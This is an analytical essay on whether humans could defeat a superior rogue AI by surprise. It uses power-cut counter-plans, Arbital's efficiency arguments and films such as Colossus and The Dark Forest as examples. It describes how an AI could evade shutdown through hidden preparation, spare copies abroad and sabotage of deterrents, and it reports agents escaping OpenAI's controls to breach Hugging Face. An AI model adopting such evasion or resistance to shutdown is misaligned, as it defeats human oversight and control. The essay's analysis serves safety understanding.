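# Could humans defeat a far more capable AI by surprise?

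## Why a stronger planner is expected to see the plan coming

When someone proposes switching off a dangerous AI, the question arises of whether people could defeat a far more capable system by surprise. To do so, they would have to act in a way the AI had neither foreseen nor prepared for. People doubt this would work largely because an AI clever enough to threaten everyone is probably clever enough to expect resistance.

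The opponent in these discussions is usually a hypothetical AI called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the word its modern sense in a 2014 book, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains", as quoted in Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has a slightly stricter definition in its entry *Superintelligent*. It requires a superintelligence to beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except where perfect play leaves no room for improvement, as in tic-tac-toe.

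In the United States, the phrase now has a second, official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies must now use the new term, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The official use includes ordinary chatbots, which Bostrom's does not.

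A rogue AI is an AI that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It need not be a superintelligence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were rogue, but their behavior can be explained without assuming they were superintelligent.

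### Cutting the power

Suppose a rogue AI runs in many data centres, and a group of officials secretly prepares to cut the electricity to all of them in the same minute. This is a counter-plan, which is a human plan to stop or disable an AI that is working against people. A counter-plan needs four things to succeed by surprise.

1. The preparation stays hidden. Grid operators, data-centre staff and several governments must each learn something, and none of it may reach the AI.
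2. The AI has not foreseen the idea. Perfect secrecy about the meetings is worth little if the AI thought of a power cut a year ago and got ready for one.
3. The blow lands before the AI can reply. If the first sites go dark ten minutes before the last, the AI has ten minutes.
4. Nothing that matters survives. A single working copy elsewhere, with the means to spread, can undo the whole effort.

The plan works only if all four conditions hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the plan would work about 41 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, it would work about 6 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured such probabilities, but they show that a plan can be likely to succeed at each step and still be likely to fail overall.

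Present-day computing already makes some of the conditions hard to meet. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. The essay *Un-unpluggability*, prompted by British foreign-policy officials asking whether we could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous, lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down. Enough of any one of them can be sufficient. Fast gains in power leave less time to act. If nobody notices the gains or the harmful aims, nobody starts planning. Redundancy and replication allow parts or copies of the system to survive. Active defences, from cyberattack to propaganda, make a shutdown harder to attempt. The remaining property, dependence, is the least like science fiction. Once livelihoods rest on a system, many people have reason to resist its removal,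 and it becomes unclear who would pull the plug. A plan that needs all those people's consent cannot be kept secret from them.

Some counter-plans do not rely on surprise. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch", which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. Axios reports on both, so an AI can read about them. Their designers assume that the AI could not use this knowledge to get around the controls. If that assumption holds, the controls need not be secret or new. It may not hold against a system much more capable than the designers, and the think tank itself says that existing versions of the chip technology would need hardening.

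### The basic argument

The case against the secret power cut goes roughly as follows:

1. People can think of the plan.
2. A better planner can probably think of any plan that people can think of, including plans against itself.
3. The plan would frustrate what the AI is trying to do, so the AI has a reason to prepare.
4. It can prepare early, while its behaviour still appears harmless.
5. So when people act, they probably meet an opponent that is ready.

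An AI would hardly need to be a better planner than people to expect a power cut. Unplugging the machine is the first idea most people have. Journalists write about it, and a system trained on human writing has encountered it many times. Superior ability matters only for less obvious plans, where the argument depends on the AI being able to think of whatever people can.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes that claim precise. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if its strategy always has at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy a human could think of for it. For this to hold in general, the agent must be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as people can. A companion entry, *Advanced agent properties*, concludes that in a conflict, efficiency relative to human civilisation is enough for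 an AI to "anticipate any tactic a human has thought of".

The definition gives a test for counter-plans. If a human can see after five minutes' thought that another action would serve the AI better than the one a plan expects, an efficient AI will not take the expected action, unless that action has a hidden merit or the alternative has a hidden flaw. For example, a plan might require the AI to keep every copy of itself on one power grid, when it would do better to put a copy somewhere else. Such a plan depends on the AI missing something that its opponents found obvious.

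The entry's main precedent for efficiency is the stock market. Share prices of large companies are often wrong, but almost nobody can reliably predict a month ahead whether they will rise or fall by ten per cent. This is a precedent only for estimates, because markets do not choose strategies, as the entry concedes. It also acknowledges that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains, and that even chess programs far above any human player make some mistakes. In the discussion below the entry, one critic objects that being smarter than people in every way is enough for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. The reply grants that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

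That exchange supports the argument that an AI would anticipate obvious plans, but weakens the broader claim that it has already thought of whatever we come up with. An AI can think of keeping a spare copy without being efficient in every domain, so the argument about obvious plans needs much weaker assumptions. The broader claim does require efficiency in every domain, which nobody has observed in any system. People might try to exploit this difference by choosing a plan so odd that the AI would overlook it, but they would be judging its oddness by human standards, without knowing what the AI finds odd.

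An AI could start preparing months before people become alarmed and begin work on a counter-plan. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI smarter than humans would by default have a strong incentive to bide its time and conceal its plans until it was too late for humans to respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might have code running on stolen computers, or in a data centre whose owners would refuse to turn it off.

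This step also depends on assumptions. The AI must have aims that a shutdown would frustrate, know that it runs on hardware with an off-switch, and plan backwards from its aims to its actions. It must also prepare without leaving traces, though moving a large model takes bandwidth, accounts and money. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. This is a company's claim made with hindsight, but it does show that the AI has to appear harmless while it prepares, and could fail to.

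### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

We can predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing what it would do, though people often argue that we can't. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI safety, makes this point with chess. You can predict that you would lose to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, even though you can't predict every move he would make. If you could, you could play those moves yourself and would be as good as he is.

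Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's next move but confident of the outcome it will reach. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot guess whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that it will end up at the airport. For that prediction to be reasonable, Yudkowsky says, you must believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows enough about the city. Predicting that an AI would defeat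 a counter-plan likewise requires beliefs about what the AI wants, how skilled it is, and how well it knows the situation, and a critic can dispute any of them.

You can be more confident of an outcome than of any step towards it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. On each turn, you write down how likely you think each of its legal moves is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5 per cent. Imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On each turn, you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because you know that Deep Blue chooses moves *because* they lead to a win, and your list of probabilities doesn't include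 that knowledge.

The thought experiment also changes how to read an apparent blunder. A move you thought unlikely improves your prospects if RandomBlue makes it, but worsens them if Deep Blue does, because Deep Blue has probably seen something you missed. Officials who found that a rogue AI had left its main power line unguarded would have to decide which program the AI more closely resembled, and if they decided on Deep Blue, the unguarded line would be a reason to worry.

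Vinge's principle is the general rule behind the chess example. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy says that better-than-random guesses remain possible. A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person with pencil and paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations and get every move right. This is true in principle, but the game would be over long before the person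 worked out the first move, so the principle depends on an unstated time limit, which a counter-plan also has.

The principle that the weaker side cannot predict the stronger is often taken to imply that the stronger side can predict the weaker. It doesn't imply this, and a claim about the AI's foresight requires it. A chess champion may have no idea which bad move a beginner will make next, but he wins anyway because he has an answer to all of them.

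### Options that nobody has listed

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when you cannot list all its options. Human planners may list everything they think an AI could do when its power is cut, and the AI may then do something else. This is usually because they are less intelligent than the AI, but an intelligence gap does not have this effect in every domain. In tic-tac-toe, people who know the basic strategies already play perfectly, so no intelligence can do better than draw against them. For an agent to be uncontainable, the domain has to be rich, meaning that further search keeps turning up better options. A problem with one unreachable solution and nothing useful around it is not rich in this sense, according to Arbital, and a superintelligence might do no better at it than a person.

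The real world allows many more strategies than a game does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a tic-tac-toe player that escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Similarly, an AI facing a power cut could try to influence the person who gives the order instead of fighting over electricity.

In the strong form of this argument, the agent knows facts that people lack. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution because they lacked the physics. If an AI had options of this kind, human planners could not prepare for them even after seeing them on paper.

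The same entry notes that an agent can be unpredictable without being smarter. It may search a part of the space that its opponent handles badly, and be "dumber or less competent overall". The entry makes this point about odd AI programs surprising humans, but the reasoning also applies to humans surprising an AI. People might have options that a superior AI fails to list, because human minds and habits lead them to places where it does not look. This is the most promising route to a real surprise, but it requires a gap in the AI's search, which efficiency rules out by definition.

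### What "it would foresee this" can mean

Someone who says that an AI would foresee the power cut may mean that it would predict the exact act, such as which engineers will open which breakers at three on Tuesday morning. That prediction requires a lot of detailed information, and the people planning the cut can make it harder by keeping the details secret or choosing the day by coin toss.

The claim may also be that the AI has covered a class of attacks, which means it has prepared so that no attack of that kind is decisive, without predicting which one will come. An AI with copies on three continents and its own generators has covered the loss of power, whether a government or a storm causes it. Engineers routinely prepare this way. According to *Un-unpluggability*, saying that a design has a single point of failure is a devastating criticism among software engineers, who explicitly discuss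 how to keep a service running if someone pulls the power supply on some of the machines. People have therefore already built part of the protection against a power cut, for their customers and without a rogue AI in mind.

Finally, the speaker may mean that the AI would recover afterwards. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares Yudkowsky's examples to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room at that temperature, although nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on. It turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold, whatever the cause, so it doesn't need a weather forecast. An AI would be doing the same kind of thing if it lost nine-tenths of its machines to an attack it never imagined and then rebuilt itself from the rest.

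The AI can cover a kind of attack, or recover from one, without predicting the particular plan. The officials may keep the date, the method and every name secret, and still lose to a copy that the AI placed abroad a year earlier simply because spare copies are useful. Even a counter-plan that the AI fails to predict will work only if it uses a kind of attack that the AI has not covered and leaves too little behind for the AI to recover.

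However, covering each further class of attack takes hardware, money or human helpers, so an AI short of these has to leave some classes open even if it can name them all. People can also defend against whole classes of attack. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could vastly expand the amount of formally verified software, whose security properties have been mathematically proven. A proof that rules out a whole type of intrusion protects against both clever and stupid versions of it, so defenders don't have to guess which the AI will try.

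### Where the argument could fail

The AI's lead over humans may be small. Yampolskiy proposes a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the two sides, so an AI slightly better than its opponents would get only a slight advantage in foresight. A critic in the comments on Arbital's entry on advanced agents complains that writers on the subject shift between discussing an AI of extreme power and one at an intermediate level, which beats people at some tasks and loses to them at others. The basic argument is strongest for an AI of extreme power, but an emergency could well occur when AI is at the intermediate level.

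Barak and Edelman see the relevant contest as one between an AI that pursues long-term plans and humans who have AI tools of their own, which narrow the gap by making the humans more capable. This argument assumes that the tools keep working for the humans during the conflict.

A stronger planner may still lack information. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, calls games "a very, very unusual thing" in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2021). In chess and Go, both players see every piece at all times, but an AI would not observe a conversation between two people in a field with their phones at home. According to Arbital, even an efficient agent is not all-knowing. A superintelligence could not be expected to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, only to avoid errors that people could predict. It might assign a sensible probability to a power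 cut this year and still not know that one will happen tonight.

The AI may also know that a second site would help but lack the means to get one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Kapoor adds, in an episode published by the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield power. This is a good reason to expect an AI to be weak early on, but it is less reassuring once people have chosen to give the AI money, machines and authority. Choices like these create the dependence described in *Un-unpluggability*.

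The last doubt is whether skill carries over from one domain to another. Barak and Edelman think that superior intelligence helps a great deal in engineering but much less in long-term strategy, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to see far ahead. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Those who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and those who became doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. This comparison is suggestive at best, because pay is a crude measure of strategic skill, and the whole sample lies within the ordinary human range, so we can infer little from it about a mind far outside that range. A stronger reason to doubt that skill carries over is that people have beaten Go programs that no human can match in normal play.

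## Films and novels: when the machine is fooled and when it is not

Far more people have watched a film in which somebody outwits a machine than have watched a human beat a Go program. These stories are useful because the audience sees the whole plan, including whatever the enemy overlooked, so we can ask what the stronger side has to miss for the human plan to work. In *Independence Day*, for example, the aliens have to let in a ship that they lost half a century earlier.

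### An ambush at the destination

The opponent in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is an AI called the Entity. It started as a cyberweapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. It tricked the crew into sinking the submarine with their own torpedo, then disappeared into the world's networks. The Entity predicts what people will do, and an assassin named Gabriel acts for it.

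The Entity's forecasts are good. It predicts that Paris, who works for Gabriel, will betray them both because the hero, Ethan Hunt, spared her life. Gabriel tries to kill her first, but she lives long enough to rescue Hunt and tell him that the key everyone is chasing belongs to the *Sevastopol*. Gabriel also announces, presumably based on the Entity's forecast, that he will have this key the next day if one of two women dies. One of them dies and he gets the key, but Hunt steals it from his pocket.

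The Entity judges people correctly but relies on a man who leaves a witness alive and doesn't notice a thief. An AI that has to act through people can fail through their carelessness. This helps the human side even if nobody out-thinks the AI, but only as long as the AI needs such helpers.

The key opens a chamber in the wreck that holds the Entity's source code, which someone could use to destroy or control it. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear weapons and intends to launch them. It wants to wait out the war in a digital bunker in South Africa, and it demands that Hunt give it access. Hunt's team combines a module from the wreck with malware that a colleague wrote. Just before the launch, the Entity heads for the bunker's mainframe but ends up in a physical drive instead.

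This plan is better than it looks because Hunt knows where the Entity wants to end up, even though he could never match it move for move. Someone who wanted to stop the driver in Yudkowsky's airport example could wait at the airport without guessing the turns. People who know a superior opponent's goal might likewise lay a trap there without predicting the moves in between. But the opponent also knows where it is going, and therefore where a trap would be.

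The Entity could have sent in a small part of itself first to test its refuge, and it could have left a copy elsewhere. Hunt's plan works only if it does neither and moves everything it has into a single container that its enemies have had time to prepare. A viewer can think of both precautions in about a minute, so the Entity fails Arbital's test of efficiency.

### A dog and an old spaceship

PAL, the AI in the animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), is more careful. It is a virtual assistant whose inventor declares it obsolete, and it takes revenge by ordering his new home robots to capture every human on Earth. Two defective robots tell the Mitchell family about a kill code that would shut everything down. Household appliances with PAL chips attack the family when they try to upload the code from a shopping mall. When the Mitchells reach PAL's headquarters disguised as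 robots, PAL plays the father a recording in which his daughter Katie admits she only pretended to have faith in him. He is so upset that he gives the family away, and PAL reprograms the two robots and has the code destroyed.

The family wins with help from its pug, Monchi. The sight of him causes an error in the robots' programming, so Katie and her brother carry him into the building. Later the two defective robots break free of PAL's control and upload a home video of him, which saves Katie after PAL drops her from its lair. While the family is still fighting the other robots, Katie throws PAL into a glass of water, destroying PAL and disabling them.

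The robots break down in front of the real dog before the video goes out, so PAL has had a warning and could have stopped them from reacting to pictures of the dog. PAL has also built an army that stops working when PAL does, and it exists only on one device that water can destroy.

*The Mitchells vs. the Machines* is the silliest of the films in which the humans win, but its central idea is the most realistic. The family's pug is an exploit, a repeatable way to make a strong system blunder without being better at the task overall. The Mitchells find the flaw by luck, because they happen to own an animal that nobody tested the robots on. Neither side had thought to look for a weakness there. PAL's mistake is failing to respond once the weakness appears, and a more capable system would probably respond better.

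*Independence Day* (1996) has aliens in place of an AI. Their ships cross interstellar space and have force fields that nuclear weapons can't penetrate. One of their fighters crashed near Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947, and the American government has repaired it. David Levinson, a technician, develops a computer virus with the researchers who look after the fighter. He and a pilot fly the fighter into the mothership and upload the virus, which brings down the shields. A nuclear missile then destroys the mothership while pilots around the world attack the smaller ships.

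For this to work, the aliens must not ask why a fighter missing for 49 years is coming in to dock. Checking its identity would have been enough to stop the attack. They must also have connected their systems so that a small docked craft can switch off the whole fleet's shields. Human software engineers warn each other about such single points of failure, and the aliens, who have presumably had computers for longer than we have, should know about them too.

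Other parts of the plan are sensible. The aliens coordinate their first attack through Earth's own satellites, so the Americans contact other countries in Morse code. The government has also studied an alien ship for decades, and the aliens behave as though they don't know this. People might have a similar advantage over an AI, since they built it and can keep older versions to study. But to rely on that advantage, they would have to assume the AI had never considered what its makers know about it.

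### A machine that waits

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a novel by D. F. Jones, a supercomputer called Colossus controls the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. To protect it from the Soviet Union, its designers have put it deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and a radioactive moat. Because it has had its own power supply since before anyone had a reason to turn it off, nobody can stop it by secretly cutting the power.

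Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two computers begin to communicate in a language no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet town. The humans then secretly try to regain control.

Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, arranges to meet Guardian's Soviet designer in Europe. Colossus finds out, has the Soviet designer killed, and puts Forbin under surveillance 24 hours a day. Forbin then tells Colossus that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress, hoping Colossus will leave them unmonitored in bed. It does, and they use the time to plan.

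The main plan is to disarm the missiles by replacing their triggers with undetectable fakes, which should take three years. When Colossus orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, the technicians seem to have an excuse to open the missiles much sooner. Meanwhile, programmers try to overload the computer with a modified test program during routine maintenance. The overload fails and Colossus has the programmers executed, but it doesn't react to the continuing work on the missiles. Forbin's side believes the missile plan is working. Then Colossus announces that it has been watching the sabotage all along and detonates two missiles, killing thousands.

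The bedroom conversations do seem to be private. This meets the first condition for a surprise, that the preparations stay hidden, but only while the preparations consist of talk. Carrying out the plan means sending people to open missiles, and Colossus can watch the missiles. That lets it detect any kind of tampering with them, even if it never anticipated fake triggers.

Forbin's worse error is to assume that Colossus hasn't noticed the plot because it hasn't reacted. An opponent that has noticed a plot may behave for a while just like one that hasn't, especially if it gains something by waiting, as Colossus gains the chance to stage a demonstration. Human planners could guard against this error by asking how the machine would act if it already knew, and whether they had seen it act differently. In the film they haven't, so their only reason for confidence is that they are still alive.

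### Plans kept in the head

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) takes secrecy further. An alien civilisation, Trisolaris, has sent an invasion fleet that will reach Earth in about 400 years. Meanwhile, it spies on humanity through sophons, invisible supercomputers that observe everything people do and hold back human science. Sophons can't read thoughts, so the United Nations appoints four people, called Wallfacers, to devise strategies that they tell no one, and gives them almost unlimited resources. Some of Trisolaris's human supporters, called Wallbreakers, try to discover the Wallfacers' plans.

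| Wallfacer | Secret plan | What Trisolaris must not work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick Tyler, former US defence secretary | Pretend to defect to the invading fleet, then attack it | That the defection is false | A Wallbreaker exposes the plan |
| Manuel Rey Diaz, former president of Venezuela | Threaten to destroy the Solar System by crashing Mercury into the Sun | What he is building, until he can carry out the threat | A Wallbreaker exposes the plan |
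| Bill Hines, neuroscientist and former president of the European Commission | Spread defeatism so that people will try to escape into space | That he wants people to flee | His wife, a Wallbreaker, exposes the plan |
| Luo Ji, sociologist and former astronomer | Threaten to broadcast the position of Trisolaris | How he will get a broadcast past its jamming, until he can send one | Trisolaris turns its fleet away |

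Three of the four Wallfacers fail even though the enemy never reads their minds. To carry out his plan, each man has to say things, give orders and build things, and the Wallbreakers can observe all of this and ask what purpose would explain it. The Wallfacers' unlimited resources make this easier, because a person who can requisition anything reveals a good deal by what he chooses.

The office of Wallfacer also gives the planners away, because everyone knows that a Wallfacer is hiding a strategy and observers treat whatever he does as a clue. Another character, Zhang Beihai, has better cover as a political officer in the Chinese navy. He secretly believes that Earth is doomed and that people must escape, but his job is to persuade others that Earth will win, and he does it, so his conduct has an ordinary explanation. This suggests that routine work would hide a real counter-plan better than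 a secret committee would, at least from an opponent that looks for anything unusual.

Another drawback of keeping a plan in one person's head is that nobody else can check it for mistakes. A group that stopped consulting each other to hide from a superior AI would lose one of the main ways people correct each other, while facing an opponent likely to find any error.

Luo Ji's plan starts from the idea, which the novel calls the dark forest hypothesis, that if a civilisation reveals its location, another will almost certainly destroy it. He tests this by broadcasting the position of a star 50 light-years away and hibernating until the result is known. Trisolaris understands what he has discovered and, as a competent opponent should, tries to block this whole class of attack by sending probes to jam any further broadcasts from Earth.

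Two hundred years later, after a single Trisolaran probe has destroyed Earth's space fleet, Luo finds a way around the jamming. He then threatens to broadcast Trisolaris's position, which would probably get both Trisolaris and nearby Earth destroyed. Trisolaris diverts its fleet and agrees to help human science advance.

### When foresight helps the weaker side

Luo wins by deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening a loss the attacker would rather avoid. Unlike a surprise attack, which works better the less the enemy foresees, a threat works only if the enemy foresees the consequences of ignoring it. If Trisolaris were too stupid to understand the dark forest, Luo's transmitter would not deter it, and using the transmitter would doom everyone.

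Suppose an attacker expects to gain G if it attacks safely and to lose L if the defender carries out its threat. If the attacker thinks the defender will do so with probability p, it should hold back whenever p × L is greater than G. When the loss is ten times the gain, any p above 10 per cent is enough. The defender has to hold at risk something the attacker values highly, but it doesn't have to be certain to act or be cleverer than the attacker.

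Foresight still matters in estimating p. A more intelligent attacker is better at judging whether the defender would carry out a threat, which helps a defender who would and exposes one who is bluffing. Luo's threat would destroy his own planet, so his enemy has good reason to wonder whether he would go through with it.

Deterrence is probably the best idea in any of these stories for a weaker side that can't hope to surprise a stronger one, but it is hard to apply to a rogue AI. The AI must want to keep something that people can still destroy while it is working against them. Spare copies reduce L, and the AI can lower p by sabotaging the mechanism or persuading whoever controls it not to act. Even if the threat works, the AI is still there, so people have to maintain the threat indefinitely.

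Luo's plan also needs surprise, because he has to build the transmitter before he can threaten anyone with it, and Trisolaris is trying to prevent that. Rey Diaz's plan, also based on mutual destruction, fails because a Wallbreaker exposes it. Luo needs the enemy not to foresee his way around the jamming until the transmitter is ready. After that, he wants the enemy to understand everything. This is easier than keeping a secret up to the moment of attack, but a superior opponent could still defeat the plan by guarding against the right class of weapons early enough.

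Colossus instead uses deterrence against humans. It controls governments by threatening them with missiles, and it needs little insight into people to do this because they can foresee what it will do if they disobey. Trying to disarm the missiles is therefore a sensible plan, since success would remove the threat without anyone having to destroy the computer.

### Why the machine usually loses

A film about an AI that anticipates everything is hard to sell because the heroes lose. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom asking when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and without another civilisation taking its place. Bostrom argued that this ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes repel the robots, but wouldn't be much fun to watch. AISafety.info similarly notes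 that some very dangerous scenarios would make dull stories, and so get less coverage in fiction.

In *Colossus*, the machine wins. A critic at the *Chicago Reader* thought the film was above-average science fiction but complained that it lacked an effective ending. It took $308,828 at the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked, while *Independence Day* took more than $817 million worldwide. The comparison is weak evidence of what audiences want, because the films differ in budget, stars, marketing and 26 years of inflation. But a studio deciding whether to finance another film in which the machine wins would have found it discouraging.

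The audience also has to understand how the heroes win. A film has a couple of hours to introduce the enemy, establish its weakness and show someone exploiting it, so the trick has to be simple, such as a virus, a dog or a false refuge. But an enemy cleverer than everyone in the cinema could presumably think of any trick they can grasp in a few minutes. A plan that would work against such an enemy might be long, technical and mostly about logistics. Novels have more room, which may be one reason *The Dark Forest* can include three failed plans and a theory of cosmic sociology.

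The third difficulty is the one John Campbell pointed out to Vernor Vinge, that writers can't easily script a mind cleverer than their own. One way around this is to give the machine the writer's knowledge of how the story ends without showing how it got there. Sargent's film doesn't need to explain how Colossus sees through the plot, only to reveal that it has been watching.

This technique works for a machine that wins, but a machine that loses has to make a mistake that the writer can think of. A machine more intelligent than the writer could probably recognise that mistake too. The writer can make the mistake plausible by giving the machine a blind spot, such as arrogance or contempt for human feelings, but then the heroes win because of the blind spot, even though they appear to win by being clever.

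Jones did bring Colossus down in the sequels to his novel, but people couldn't beat the machine he had created, so he brought in Martians who could. *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the last of the trilogy, opens with the computer out of action and the Martians arriving on Earth. They have vast intellects of their own and explain to Forbin why they wanted Colossus immobilised.

Production decisions shape these enemies too. The makers of the *Mission: Impossible* films came up with the Entity after the actor they had first cast as the villain dropped out. Roland Emmerich and Dean Devlin, who wrote *Independence Day*, were tired of aliens who arrive in secret and hide in fields. Emmerich asked whether, after crossing the galaxy, you would hide on a farm or make a big entrance. A film director would choose the big entrance, but an invader with something to lose might prefer to hide.

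### Treating stories as observations

Generalising from fictional evidence means treating events in a story as observations of how the world works. People do this when they say that a computer virus would stop a superior enemy because one did in *Independence Day*, or that an AI would see through a plan to disarm its missiles because Colossus did. It is a mistake whichever side wins, and people who worry about AI are as capable of making it as people who don't.

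Hardly anyone puts it so plainly. In the essay, Yudkowsky mainly criticizes a less obvious version, in which people know that a film isn't true but still start their thinking from it. He writes that when he tried to explain advanced AI, more than half of his listeners first mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He gives several reasons why this is a poor place to start, even for someone who tries to correct for Hollywood's preference for happy endings.

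One reason is that stories contain no probabilities. A forecaster can say that an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of being vulnerable to one weapon and a 20 per cent chance of being vulnerable to another, but a novelist has to choose what happens, even if the characters don't know. Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the probabilities, with a hero who enters an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Readers then remember the novelist's choices under one short name, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and forget how many separate guesses it contains.

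His next argument concerns how a possibility comes to deserve attention. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures, or about a million million million million million, and a particular film describes one of them. Each bit of evidence rules out half of those that remain, so it takes 98 bits to reach a shortlist of four and only two more to find the right one. Asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* puts one candidate on the shortlist without any of the evidence needed to get it there. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why "I'm not saying it will happen, I'm just asking" isn't a neutral way to begin.

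*The Matrix* also influences which questions people ask. It brings to mind a long war between humans and robot armies, so people ask who would win and who deserves to. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or whether there would be a war at all. Most of the films discussed here narrow the question of surprise in a similar way. They begin after the enemy has revealed itself, when people are already looking for a weakness, but an AI that prepared early and stayed hidden might leave people no time to look for one.

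Yudkowsky admits that he once treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion about whether brain-computer interfaces would greatly increase intelligence, someone cited a character in a Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the medical history of a fictional character. The novel was evidence only of how Vinge had chosen to write the character, and his reasons might have had nothing to do with his forecasts.

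A choice like that may still carry a little information. A well-informed author who has thought hard about a subject may put some of that thought into the story, and Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice should get whatever weight it merits as evidence. That weight is small because the reader can't tell what the author believed from what the plot required.

Fiction can also be useful without being evidence. AISafety.info recommends treating stories "as illustrations rather than arguments". One of its examples is King Midas, who gets exactly what he asked for but has failed to think through the consequences. His story illustrates how a powerful AI could cause a disaster by following an instruction to the letter. The site also reports that several writers defend the *Terminator* films. An AI would have little reason to build killer robots in human form, but Skynet, the AI in the films, fights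 back when people try to disable it. This makes it easy to remember that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards.

A fictional example is useful if its mechanism still works without the author's plot conveniences. Luo's threat still makes sense without the sophons, the Wallfacers and the cosmic sociology, because we can state the conditions for deterrence and check whether they hold in another conflict. Forbin's mistake doesn't depend on the computer either, since anyone can misread an enemy's silence. But the attack on the mothership works only because two screenwriters decided that nobody aboard would check an incoming ship, and the film gives no other reason to expect it to succeed.

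### Whether stories change beliefs about AI

Yudkowsky supposes that a two-hour film could considerably damage a person's judgement. Studies of whether science fiction affects attitudes to AI and robots have had mixed results.

In March 2020, the National Opinion Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,900 American adults online for a survey reported by the University of Delaware. Among people who frequently watched science fiction, 67 per cent thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it. Similarly, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary findings that people who had seen more films about robots had more positive attitudes towards robots. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, contributed to this pattern.

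If these films mainly taught people to fear machines, we might expect the opposite. But both results are correlations. People who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and that alone could explain a gap of 12 percentage points. News coverage may also matter. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a nationally representative online panel how they think about AI. Some respondents described it as social progress and others as a Pandora's box, and people who followed technology news were more likely to mention each idea.

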